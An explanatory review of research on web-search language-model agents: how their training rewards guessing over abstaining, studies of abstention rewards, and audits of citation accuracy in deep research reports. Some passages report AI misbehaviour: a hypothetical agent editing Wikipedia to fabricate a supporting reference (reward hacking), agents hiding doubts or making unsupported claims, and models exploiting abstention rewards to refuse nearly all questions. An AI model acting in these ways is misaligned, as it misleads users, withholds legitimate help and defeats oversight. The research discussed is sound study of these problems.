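# Societal risks of language-model agents that search the web: misleading answers, unsupervised action and unequal access

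## What a search-augmented agent is, and the three harms it is said to bring

A search-augmented agent, or search agent, is a language model that decides when to query a search engine, reads the results and continues until it answers or acts. A language model without search, such as the one behind the first version of ChatGPT, answers from information stored in its parameters during training. That information goes out of date, and where it is incomplete the model often writes something plausible but false, an error researchers call hallucination. Search lets the model look up information that is missing or outdated. People now use search agents to answer small factual questions, compile long reports with citations and, increasingly, carry out tasks on the web.

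Some researchers who train search agents have warned that the agents could mislead people, act with too little supervision and widen inequality. Each harm would start at a particular point in how an agent works.

### The loop, and where it goes wrong

*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as a loop. The model first reasons in writing about what the question asks and what it still needs to find out, then writes a query. Ordinary software sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the model's input. The model reasons again using the results, then either writes another query or gives its answer. Nobody has to approve any of these steps, and the model alone decides when it has read enough.

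The paper also shows how three agents worked on one question: which Hells Angel stabbed and beat an attendee at a 1969 rock concert in the United States? The concert was the Altamont Free Concert, where 18-year-old Meredith Hunter died, and the expected answer is Alan Passaro. Jin and colleagues trained all three agents from the same language model but gave each a different search engine, which it used both in training and on this question.

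One agent, trained with an engine that returned random passages, had learned not to search at all. It wrote from memory that the concert was Woodstock, named someone other than Meredith Hunter as the victim, and answered "Manson". Another agent had a keyword engine, which looks for pages containing the words of the query. Its first query turned up Altamont, but its next two, which were nearly identical, both returned a passage about fossil insects named after the Rolling Stones. The agent then wrote that it had identified the man as Ronnie Biggs, a name that appears nowhere in the printed results, and gave a different name as its final answer. The last agent had an engine that matches passages by meaning. Its first search found an article on Hunter's death, and it answered "Alan Passaro". The printed excerpt of the article breaks off before it names anyone, so a reader of the paper cannot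 tell whether the name came from the article or from the model's memory.

Errors can enter at every step. The agent can search for too little. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked about the father-in-law of Catherine I, a medieval Latin Empress. The question takes two searches, one for her husband and one for his father, but the agent searched only once and named the wrong man. The search engine can also return the wrong page, as it did with the fossil insects.

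An agent can also go wrong when it reads what it has found. Another question in the paper by Jin and colleagues asks which American animator's style the French film *Delicatessen* follows. An agent found a page stating that the film's North American release carried the words "presented by Terry Gilliam", then a page about a different animator, and concluded that the film was in Gilliam's style. Gilliam is the expected answer, so the agent scores full marks, but the printed passages mention only that he presented the film, not that he inspired its style. The agent's answer is an unsupported claim, meaning a statement that its cited source does not back up, whether or not the statement is true.

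Finally, the answer can leave out doubts that the agent expressed while working. Lee and colleagues print the trace of an agent looking for a political office that two successive occupants of a Scottish castle had held. The agent wrote that it lacked the information to give a specific answer. It then answered "Earl of Lauderdale", a title rather than an office, without mentioning that doubt.

In an early count of how often each kind of error occurs, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, sorted by hand 50 wrong answers from a system that could look things up in Wikipedia. Faulty reasoning, including cases where the model got stuck repeating itself, accounted for 47%, and searches that returned nothing useful accounted for 23%. Most of the rest were correct answers that the automatic scoring had failed to recognise. None were classed as hallucinations, compared with 56% of the wrong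 answers when the same model reasoned without search. The sample is small, the model dates from 2022 and its search tool was deliberately weak, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. But search probably still removes a good deal of outright invention while leaving mistakes of reasoning.

### From a short answer to an errand

With an ordinary search engine, a person planning a holiday in Paris splits the plan into queries, reads the results and combines the findings. With an agent, the person describes the holiday and the system carries out those steps. White (2024) writes in *Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents*, an article from Microsoft Research, that searchers give up control over how the system writes the answer, lose some control over the queries, and gain some over how they describe the task. They may also learn less, since working through sources is one way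 people come to understand a subject.

How much this matters depends on what the system produces. The simplest product is a search-backed answer of a paragraph or two with a few links, perhaps placed above ordinary search results. In the most basic version, the software automatically runs one search and the model only writes up the results, which makes it a borderline case of an agent. A reader who doubts the answer can open the links.

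A deep research system repeats the same search loop many more times and returns a long report with citations. An early misreading can shape every later query. To check the report, a reader has to open many sources, which is much of the work the system was supposed to save.

Other agents also fill in forms, send messages, make bookings or publish text. A mistake by one of these agents can take effect without a reader believing it, because the agent itself submits the form. White wanted agents to begin with simple jobs such as reservations, and to take control only with the permission of the people affected.

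In December 2021, the OpenAI paper *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described training the language model GPT-3 to use a text-only browser with commands to search, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, quote a passage, and stop and answer. Human judges preferred the model's answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time. Ten months later, Yao and colleagues showed that a large model could alternate between written thoughts and actions after seeing only a few worked examples, a pattern search agents still follow. By 2025, companies including OpenAI and Google were offering deep research products to the public, while academic groups trained smaller agents by trial and error. The loops have also grown longer. Yao and colleagues found no benefit in letting their system run beyond seven steps, while Lee and colleagues allow 32 turns. Commercial agents in late 2026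 increasingly combine long searches with the power to act on what they find.

### Three warnings in one paragraph

In May 2025, Jin and colleagues, of the University of Illinois and Google Cloud, warned of misleading answers, missing oversight and unequal access in one paragraph of their paper's appendix on societal impacts. They write that greater autonomy in the use of tools may lead to unintended misuse, such as "generating convincing but misleading information or automating complex ...". They add that search agents "could exacerbate access disparities" if the technology remains restricted to proprietary systems, which people can use only through the owner's product and on the owner's terms.

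The appendix asserts these things without testing them. The paper's experiments compare training rewards, underlying models and search engines, and they measure success by how well the agents answer questions. They involve no readers, no actions beyond searching, and no comparison between people with and without access to an agent. This is no great fault in a paper about training methods. Large machine-learning conferences encourage authors to discuss possible harms, and the claims here are properly hedged with "may", "could" and "if". But the paragraph in the appendix is a list of hypotheses, so citing it as a finding would be a mistake.

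In the same paragraph, Jin and colleagues write that better search agents could hallucinate less, make their workings more transparent and earn more trust from users. They expect these benefits to matter most in research, education and healthcare, where people need accurate knowledge. The paper does not test those effects on users either.

The 2025 appendix lists greater trust as a benefit, whereas Nakano and colleagues had listed it as a risk in 2021. WebGPT made false statements less often than GPT-3, but its citations also made its answers look more authoritative, and it is well documented that people over-rely on automated advice. More trust is a benefit only if it rises in step with accuracy, and the appendix gives no reason to think it will.

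The concern about misinformation has persisted. In their 2026 impact statement, Lee and colleagues write that plausible, well-formatted answers may amplify misinformation when the retrieved sources are biased, outdated or wrong. They add that more coherent output can encourage people to trust it uncritically. They do not mention missing oversight or unequal access, but the agents in their paper only search and answer, and one statement cannot show that the field has lost interest in those two harms. Still, the discussion of misleading answers has become more specific over the years and now includes a mechanism that researchers can test.

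### What would confirm each harm

Nakano and colleagues argued that assessing the risk of misleading answers requires considering both how often the system makes false statements and how likely users are to rely on them. The share of answers that leave a reader with a false belief is the share that contain a serious error multiplied by the share of those errors that the reader believes. In an invented example, an early system makes serious errors in 10% of its answers and readers believe 40% of those errors, so 4% of its answers mislead. A later system errs half as often, but it looks so reliable that readers believe 90% of its errors, so it misleads slightly more often, in 4.5% of its answers. A fair test would also compare what readers believe after using the system with what they would have believed after an ordinary search of their own, since ordinary searches mislead people too.

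Searching the web can make a model's answer worse. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, GPT-3 declined to comment, while WebGPT answered that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a failure, and WebGPT was more truthful overall. But GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged caution, declined to comment on 49% of the test questions, whereas WebGPT almost always attempted an answer and sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources to support it. Counting errors would not measure how those quotations affect readers.

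Evidence of missing oversight would be a record of actions that took effect before anyone checked them, together with an account of what those actions did. A count of unapproved steps proves little, because search agents routinely open web pages without asking permission, usually without consequence. Human oversight means a person's ability to see what an agent does, understand it, and stop or correct it in time, and a good case study would show which of those abilities was missing. Yao and colleagues hoped that written reasoning would help, because a person can inspect it and even edit it midway. But it only helps if someone reads it, and a user who receives only the answer can't see the leap to Ronnie Biggs that is obvious in the trace.

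This harm deserves to be taken more seriously now than in 2021. Nakano and colleagues imagined an agent with access to web forms that edits Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. If the agent happened to do this during training, they thought, the reward would probably reinforce it. They rated the danger from WebGPT as very low, mainly because its browser could only send queries and follow existing links. An agent that can fill in forms lacks that protection. Only records of their use can show whether such agents do damage.

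For inequality, the evidence has to show that unequal access to agents leads to unequal outcomes. Unequal access is fairly easy to establish from prices, waiting lists and terms of use, but an expensive agent that does no better than a free one harms only the people who buy it. Even if people with the best agents do better, the reason could be that they also have more money, education or time. The cleanest test would assign stronger and weaker agents at random and compare the results. Some writers use the term "agentic inequality" for the wider worry about differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal availability, quality or number of AI agents.

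This warning in the appendix is also conditional, since it applies only if the good systems are proprietary. Jin and colleagues published their code and worked with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. The size of the risk therefore depends partly on how far such open agents lag behind proprietary ones. Restricting access can also prevent harm, and Nakano and colleagues suggested limiting access to WebGPT as one way to contain its biases. Such a limit protects people from a faulty tool but also keeps them from a useful one, so an assessment should count both effects.

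## How search agents are trained, and why guessing is rewarded

The warning about convincing but misleading answers appears in a paper on training by Jin and colleagues, whose method gives some reason to expect such answers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model learns to search by trying queries, without being shown how, and keeps the habits that tend to precede a good score.

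A language model trained this way to do mathematics usually writes the whole attempt itself, but a search agent's attempt also includes three short retrieved passages for each query. The program scores only the finished attempt. The training questions came from two public collections, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Every question had a short expected answer, so declining to answer was never the right response during training.

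### The objective and the reward

Training looks for the parameters that make this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a question, y is an attempt at it with the retrieved passages included, r is the score, and E is the average over questions and attempts. The second half is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence between them is zero when the two models are equally likely to produce any given attempt, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. β sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence. Without the penalty, a model can start producing odd text that happens to score well. The penalty is also the only part of the objective that would preserve a habit of admitting ignorance, if the starting model had one.

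In the simplest version, the score is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. The agent gets 1 if its answer exactly matches the expected one and 0 otherwise. A correct answer gets 1 whether it came from a sound source, from memory or, as with *Delicatessen*, from a misread page. "I don't know" gets 0, the same as a wrong answer.

Jin and colleagues then added a format reward for putting thoughts, queries and the answer between special markers, which the software needs to distinguish queries from other text. The researchers set the size of this reward, λ_f, between 0 and 1.

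| | Correct format | Incorrect format |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 − λ_f |
| Wrong answer | λ_f | 0 |

The paper prints the code for the format check. The check tests whether the markers come in pairs and in a permitted order, but does not examine the text between them. An attempt passes even if it contains only one thought and one answer, with no search.

### A guess beats "I don't know"

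Jin and colleagues do not discuss how this reward affects an agent that has found nothing useful. The following arithmetic uses their formula to illustrate that case, but it is not a result they report.

Suppose the agent has a guess that is right with probability p. If it writes "I don't know" in the correct format, it earns λ_f, because the program treats the reply as a well-formatted wrong answer. If it writes its guess in the same format, it earns 1 when right and λ_f when wrong, an average of p + (1 − p) × λ_f. Guessing therefore earns p × (1 − λ_f) more on average, which is an advantage whenever the guess has any chance of being right. With λ_f at 0.4, the value the researchers chose for their 7-billion-parameter models, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.46 and one with a 1% chance earns 0.406, compared with 0.40 for "I don't know". Under the outcome reward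 alone, the 10% guess would earn an average of 0.1 and "I don't know" would earn nothing, so the format reward reduces the advantage of guessing but cannot remove it.

Guessing is also rewarded when answers are longer. Exact matching doesn't work for these answers, so Jin and colleagues scored them by how much they overlapped with a reference answer. A refusal would share few words with the reference and score close to zero.

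A reward that favours guessing may not change how a model behaves, because the model might rarely try refusing, or the drift penalty might keep it refusing. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested this in *EchoSpec*, using questions that require several linked searches. They deleted every passage they could find that gave the answer from the searchable collection, and told the model that it could abstain. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model abstained on 47% of these questions. They then trained it with an exact-match reward, following the recipe behind Search-R1, an agent that Jin and several co-authors released in 2025. Within 100 training steps, abstention fell to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run.

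This is good evidence that the training causes the loss, since the model, the questions and the permission to abstain stayed the same. But every model in the comparison, including the untrained one, abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was there, so the training also removed many refusals on questions that the collection could answer.

Accuracy can improve while this happens. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with a search agent trained from it, apparently on the paper's 80 validation questions. The share of correct answers rose from 41% to 51%, and the share of "I don't know" replies fell from 19% to under 4%. By subtraction, the share of wrong answers rose from 40% to about 45%. With so few questions, that rise could be chance, but the fall in "I don't know" replies is too large to dismiss as chance. Someone who looked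 only at accuracy would see the improvement but miss that the agent now almost always gives an answer.

The outcome reward also gives agents little reason to keep searching, since another search adds to the reward only if it changes the final answer. Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrased copies of a claim to the collection and found that Search-R1's searches fell from about 2.5 per question to 1.9, whether the claim was true or false. It tended to stop once a passage stated an answer. *DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write documentation, cites a result from another benchmark, SeekBench, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of the attempts examined. That figure is second-hand and depends on what SeekBench counts as sufficient, so it suggests that the problem is common but is not a reliable estimate of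 how often it occurs.

### How often the agents had to guess

The accuracy results give a rough idea of how often an agent would lack a reliable answer. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the best agents Jin and colleagues trained gave the expected answer 39% of the time with 3 billion parameters, 43% with 7 billion and 49% with 14 billion. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several linked searches, the best 14-billion-parameter agent scored 26%. Exact matching counts some correct answers as wrong because of their wording, so these scores are somewhat too low. The paper doesn't separate wrong answers from refusals.

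An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for finding good evidence. Jin and colleagues tried a version of this, adding 0.1 to the score of a wrong answer if the expected answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved passages. Accuracy did not consistently improve. For 3-billion-parameter agents, average accuracy fell from 0.389 to 0.340 in one comparison and rose from 0.382 to 0.385 in another. For 7-billion-parameter agents, it fell slightly in both comparisons. They conclude that the outcome reward already teaches an agent to write good queries.

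That may be true of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether rewarding evidence would make answers better supported. The bonus went only to wrong answers, and a correct answer without supporting evidence still earned the full reward of 1. Nobody measured how many of the correct answers had support.

The search engine made a larger difference. The agent trained on random passages stopped searching because searching never improved its score, but it still answered 24% of questions as expected from memory, including 49% of those in a trivia set. Training with a keyword engine raised the average to 35%, and training with the best engine that matches by meaning raised it to 43%. Jin and colleagues also connected agents to Google Search after training them on other engines. Average accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 26% with the best training engine to 58% with Google.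 On a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 29.5% to 31.3%, presumably because looking things up is not what makes those questions hard.

These results all come from small open-weight models from 2025, and the scores are weak evidence of how current commercial agents perform. But the incentive to guess doesn't depend on the size of the model, although a stronger model with a better search engine has fewer occasions to do so.

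### Training an agent to notice what is missing

If an agent guesses because it stopped searching too soon, training it to notice what it has not yet found might help. Lee and colleagues do this using a method called Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning (SARL). When the agent gives an answer during training, the same model receives a record of the whole search in a fresh context. The model lists the facts the question depends on, checks whether the search tried to establish each one, and ends with a verdict of complete or incomplete. The instructions count it as a failure if the agent admits that information is missing and then answers anyway, as the agent that replied "Earl of Lauderdale" did. If the verdict is incomplete, the agent receives the assessment and can search again and revise its answer.

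The agent's score is the reward for its final answer plus half of an assessment score. The reward shrinks by a fifth with each assessment after the first, so that the agent learns to search properly at the outset. The assessment score is 1 if the answer is right after the assessment, −0.1 if a wrong answer stays wrong, and −2 if a right answer becomes wrong. The assessments stop once training is over.

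Across ten sets of questions, the SARL agent averaged 0.429, against 0.345 for the best of the competing search agents, which Lee and colleagues retrained from the same model on the same data. When they replaced the assessments with random verdicts, accuracy on their validation questions ended at 41%, compared with 55.5% for the real method, so the gain does not come merely from extra chances to search. Training took 2.3 times as long as for Search-R1, and the finished agent made about eight searches per HotpotQA question, compared with about three for Search-R1.

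The agent still often misjudges what it has found and what is missing. Lee and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.2, review a sample of 100 search records. In 42% the SARL agent correctly identified both and answered correctly, compared with 24% for Search-R1. In 51% it failed to identify one of the two. SARL also gives no reward for "I don't know". If the evidence does not exist, an agent that searches thoroughly and says so gets no more reward than one that searches thoroughly and guesses, and the guess might turn out to be right. The method therefore makes guessing less often necessary but does not reduce the incentive to guess.

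### Paying an agent to abstain

To change the incentive, a scoring rule must give a wrong answer a lower score than no answer. In the basic rule that Yang and colleagues set out, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If a guess has probability p of being right, its average score is p − (1 − p) × c, which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). If c is 1, the agent should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. If c is 9, it should be at least 90% sure. The choice of c is a judgement about harm, so c should be much higher for questions about drug doses than for film trivia.

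In training, Yang and colleagues set c at 0.1, which puts the threshold at 9%. The one-in-ten hunch from the earlier example would therefore still score slightly better, on average, than abstaining. But they also added stricter rules. A right answer earned only 0.25 if the agent had not retrieved the passage that proves it, which by the same arithmetic raises the threshold to about 29%. On questions whose evidence they had deleted, abstaining earned a full point.

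Models learn very quickly to exploit rewards for abstaining, which is a reason to keep the penalty low. Liu and colleagues gave 0.5 points for "I don't know" whenever none of the model's attempts at a question was right, and the model began saying it instead of working on hard questions. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a model with no prior training in search a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing, and it ended up refusing 99.9% of questions.

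The training algorithm probably explains part of how a twentieth of a point can have this effect. Both groups used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt each question several times, subtracts the average score of those attempts from each score, and then divides by the spread of the scores. If four of five attempts are wrong and earn 0, and the fifth is a refusal that earns 0.05, the refusal counts as +2 after the division and each wrong answer as −0.5. These figures would be the same if the refusal earned 0.5. Yang and colleagues prove the equivalent result for penalties. They left the division out, having found that with it even c = 0.1 raised abstention on answerable questions to between 61% and 79% within 50 steps.

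Other groups make the reward for refusing depend on circumstances. Liu and colleagues largely withhold it early in training, while the model is still learning to search. Later, they give it only when all of the model's attempts at a question have failed and its answers do not vary too much. They report an average gain of 15.8 points on a score that combines accuracy with precision, the share of answers that are right when refusals are excluded.

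Zhang and colleagues first measure how often an ordinary search agent gets each training question right. They then give a larger reward for refusing the questions it usually gets wrong. In their preferred setting, if the agent gets a question right one time in ten, the reward is about 0.37 for refusing and 0.1 on average for guessing. If it gets the question right half the time, the reward is about 0.13 for refusing and 0.5 on average for guessing. These figures are before an adjustment that keeps the overall refusal rate on target.

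Their results show a larger gain in precision than loss in accuracy. Starting from a model already tuned on example searches, precision rose from 0.559 to 0.662 while accuracy fell from 0.552 to 0.529. As a share of all questions, including refusals, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 28%, while correct answers fell by roughly two per hundred questions. A fixed reward for refusing gave a worse trade-off. At 0.6 points per refusal, precision reached 0.750 but accuracy dropped to 0.438.

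It is less clear that the caution carries over to new conditions. When Yang and colleagues ran the released agent from Zhang and colleagues with its own prompt on questions whose evidence they had deleted, it abstained 0.0% of the time. Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and a difference in the search set-up may explain some of the gap, but abstention offers little protection if it disappears in another laboratory's test. Their own agent, based on the same 7-billion-parameter model, did better but did not solve the problem. It abstained on 37.6% of the questions with deleted evidence, but also on 27.8% of those with the evidence intact. Its precision on standard questions was 47%, compared with 37% for an agent trained on the same questions with an exact-match reward.

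These studies used small models and mostly Wikipedia questions with short answers, so the trade-off may differ for a deep research system writing a ten-page report. Refusals may also affect some users more than others. Zhang and colleagues point out that language models tend to have less knowledge of minority cultures and of topics in less widely used languages. An agent that refuses where its knowledge is weak would more often turn away people who ask about those subjects, which would reduce misleading answers but make access less equal.

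### Answering without opening the page

In the training experiments, the search engine returned passages, and the agent had no pages to open. On the live web, an agent usually gets a list of links with short extracts, called snippets, and has to decide whether to read further. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) studied that decision using 225 facts that had changed since the models' training, such as which club a footballer plays for or what a drug label warns about. A model that relies on memory gives the old answer, and a model that reads an outdated snippet may do the same.

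The researchers first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 range, with OpenAI's web search. It answered 93.5% of plain questions correctly but opened no pages in 53.6% of all search episodes. In August 2026 they asked it whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, received 18 results and opened none of them. It said yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

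Luna and six configurations of open-weight models then received the same ten search results for each fact, always including a page with the current answer. Across all seven, answers based on snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The cited page contradicted 6.4% of graded answers from snippets, and 2.3% when the model had opened the page it cited. Citation audits check for related faults in much longer reports.

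Those comparisons do not prove that skipping the page causes the errors. The weakest model, qwen3-8b, skipped pages most often and would probably have made more mistakes anyway. How often models skip pages also depends on the search tool, since Luna opened no page in only 9.9% of episodes with the fixed list. Stronger evidence comes from a smaller experiment in which Walters and colleagues asked three models to check 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs. When gemma-4-31b had to find the evidence in a list of results, it endorsed 14 of the claims, each time without opening a page. When the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia page into its input, it endorsed none.

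The outcome reward may be to blame, since it gives no credit for opening a page if the snippet already yields an answer. The experiments don't test this, because they compare finished models and not ways of training them. Reading the page also isn't always enough, since qwen3-8b still endorsed 8 of 49 outdated claims with the page in its input, down from 16. In a related test, Walters and colleagues tracked how strongly each club's name registered at successive stages of that model's processing. In the failures, the current club's name was stronger for a while, but the old club's name overtook it just before the model answered.

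## Audits of cited reports: do the sources say what the report claims?

Because a deep research report can contain more than a hundred statements and dozens of links, researchers audit such reports automatically. A program splits the report into claims, pairs each claim with its citation and fetches the cited page. It then checks whether the link works, whether the page is on topic and whether the page supports the claim. Ordinary software can test the link, but the other two checks require reading the page. A large audit involves tens of thousands of these readings, so researchers usually use another language model, called the judge, to do them.

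### One claim, three checks

Suppose a report contains this passage: "Eastmere lowered its speed limit to 30 km/h in 2021. Road deaths then fell by 40%." A link to a page on the town council's website follows the second sentence.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules that would treat each sentence of the passage as a claim. A link at the end of a passage also covers the uncited sentences before it, so both claims are checked against the council's page. Both pass the first check because the page opens, and the second because it is an article about road safety in Eastmere. In the third check, the judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in each claim with the page. The first claim passes because the page gives the new speed limit and the year. The second fails because the page gives a 40% fall in crashes and no figure for deaths.

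A reader who clicked the link would find a working page on the right subject with "40%" on it, and might well stop checking there.

The rule that applies a link to earlier sentences can make the audit too strict. If the report's link was meant only for the sentence about deaths, the audit could wrongly count the sentence about the speed limit as a citation failure.

### What the public products produced

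Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues presented the audit *DeepTRACE* at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It compared each statement in a report with every source the report listed, including those the statement did not cite. If the Eastmere report also listed police statistics showing a 40% fall in deaths, DeepTRACE would count the statement as supported but its citation as inaccurate.

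The researchers put 303 questions to the public websites of ChatGPT, Perplexity, You.com, Microsoft's Bing and Copilot, and Google's Gemini. There were 168 questions about public debates and 135 from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. The researchers tested both short search-backed answers and deep research modes, and their results describe the products as of 27 August 2025. They evaluated each answer on eight measures based on users' complaints in an earlier study. The table gives the results for two of the deep research systems.

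| Measure | What it counts | GPT-5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Debate answers without statements on both sides | 54.7% | 80.1% |
| Overconfident answers | One-sided answers with the top rating for confident language | 15.2% | 11.2% |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help answer the question | 87.5% | 12.4% |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites | 0% | 14.5% |
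| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 12.5% | 53.6% |
| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to cover the supported statements | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose page supports the statement | 79.1% | 50.3% |
| Citation thoroughness | Supporting sources that the report actually cites, statement by statement | 87.5% | 27.1% |

The *DeepTRACE* abstract reports citation accuracy of 40–80% across systems. GPT-5's deep research mode scored highest at 79.1%, while You.com's scored 72.3%, Copilot's 62.1% and Perplexity's 58.0%. Two configurations fell below the stated range: You.com's ARI research product, at 39.3%, and GPT-5 with ordinary web search, at 31.4%. Gemini's accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in its text.

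Other figures in that table look odd too. For three of the seven configurations, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported ones add up to exactly 100%, though nothing in the definitions links the two. GPT-5's deep research mode scores exactly 87.5% on three measures. For Perplexity's deep research mode, the averages imply about six citations per report, more than half of them accurate, yet almost none of its relevant statements had support from any source. There may be innocent explanations, but the unsupported-statement figures are too doubtful to use for ranking the deep research products. The figures for short search-backed answers, where between 23% and 47% of relevant statements lacked support, show no such pattern.

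The debate questions showed that many answers gave only one side, a problem that checking individual citations cannot catch. Each question leaned one way, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions, even though its reports averaged 142 statements. Copilot did so on 95% of them, and ARI on none. GPT-5 wrote a largely one-sided case for banning bottled water when asked why it should be banned, and argued against a ban when asked why it should not be.

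The wording of the questions explains part of this, because someone who asks "why" is asking for reasons. But a person who starts with an opinion may receive a long, well-cited case for it, and every citation could be accurate. The deep research modes were more cautious in tone, though. Fewer than 20% of their debate answers counted as overconfident, compared with 82% of Perplexity's short answers and 71% of GPT-4.5's.

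### Working links, missing support

Onweller and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) published their audit in May 2026. They tested 14 language models rather than finished products, giving them the same kind of search agent and a set of 130 questions from two public collections. They then ran the three checks on the resulting reports. Selected results follow, with the three open-weight models at the bottom.

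| Model | Questions that yielded usable citations | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |
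| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |

For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. All 11 proprietary models cited pages on the right topic more than 80% of the time, but the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 39% to 77%. Newer or larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than its predecessor, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, reached 68.9%, well ahead of GPT-5.4.

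Most attempts by the open-weight models produced no usable citations, so nobody could judge their sources. These models also made only 7 to 60 tool calls (requests to outside software such as a search engine), compared with 73 to 211 for the proprietary models. All three open-weight models date from 2024 or 2025, so they are a poor guide to those of late 2026.

It is unclear how many questions these results are based on. The success rates include 83.3%, 93.3% and 16.7%, which no whole number of successes out of 130 questions would give. Each of the 14 rates matches a whole number of successes out of 30. If each model's rate is based on 30 questions, Pixtral Large's support rate of 51.4% comes from only five reports.

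Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. When they raised it from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The paper reports an average drop of "approximately 42%", which is the mean of 62 and 22 percentage points. This average describes neither model well, because GPT-5.4 lost almost four fifths of its initial rate and Claude Opus 4.6 lost a little over a quarter.

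GPT-5.4's support rate fell 33 points between 2 and 10 tool calls, drifted down from 46% to 37% by 100 calls, and then dropped sharply at 150, while Claude Opus 4.6's declined more gradually. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage. The rates at two calls, 78.6% and 80.0%, could come from as few as 14 and 5 citations (11 of 14 and 4 of 5). Support fell in both models and over several settings, so some decline is likely, but its size is much less certain.

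Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model with too much material mixes up its sources. They did not test that explanation against others, such as that longer research may lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the first explanation. It examines three open-source deep research systems, each of which divides the work among components that pass notes to one another. The researchers checked samples of sentences against the material each component had received. Components that condensed one page at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the component that summarised all the pages from a search together made mistakes in 62%. Extra searches give a system more pages to combine, and many of the mistakes seem to arise when it combines them.

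### Links to pages that may never have existed

A dead link can mean that a page has disappeared or that the model made up the address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to distinguish the two in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They drew on two collections with 221,111 links in total, tested whether links opened, and looked up dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't.

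Ten systems from 2024 and 2025 answered a set of 100 research questions, and their answers account for only 23,269 of the links. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of the links in these answers did not open, and between 3% and 13% were classed as hallucinated, meaning they had apparently never existed. Google's deep research agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the worst rates, with 18.5% of links not opening and 13.3% hallucinated. The rates for OpenAI's agent were 10.1% and 3.5%.

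Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But nearly three quarters of the deep research links came from Google's agent, and OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight ordinary search models. The higher rate therefore reflects one Google product more than deep research agents in general.

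The method also cannot show that a page "never existed". The archive does not cover the whole web, so a real page that vanished before anyone archived it counts as invented. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, partly because they set aside ambiguous links, but gaps in the archive inflate the rates.

The larger collection holds 168,021 links from three models answering experts' questions in 32 fields, and 8.2% of those links did not open. The researchers took the links from the lists of sources the search tools returned, not from the answers themselves, so readers may never have seen some of the dead ones. Rates varied by field. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.0% of links were dead in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine.

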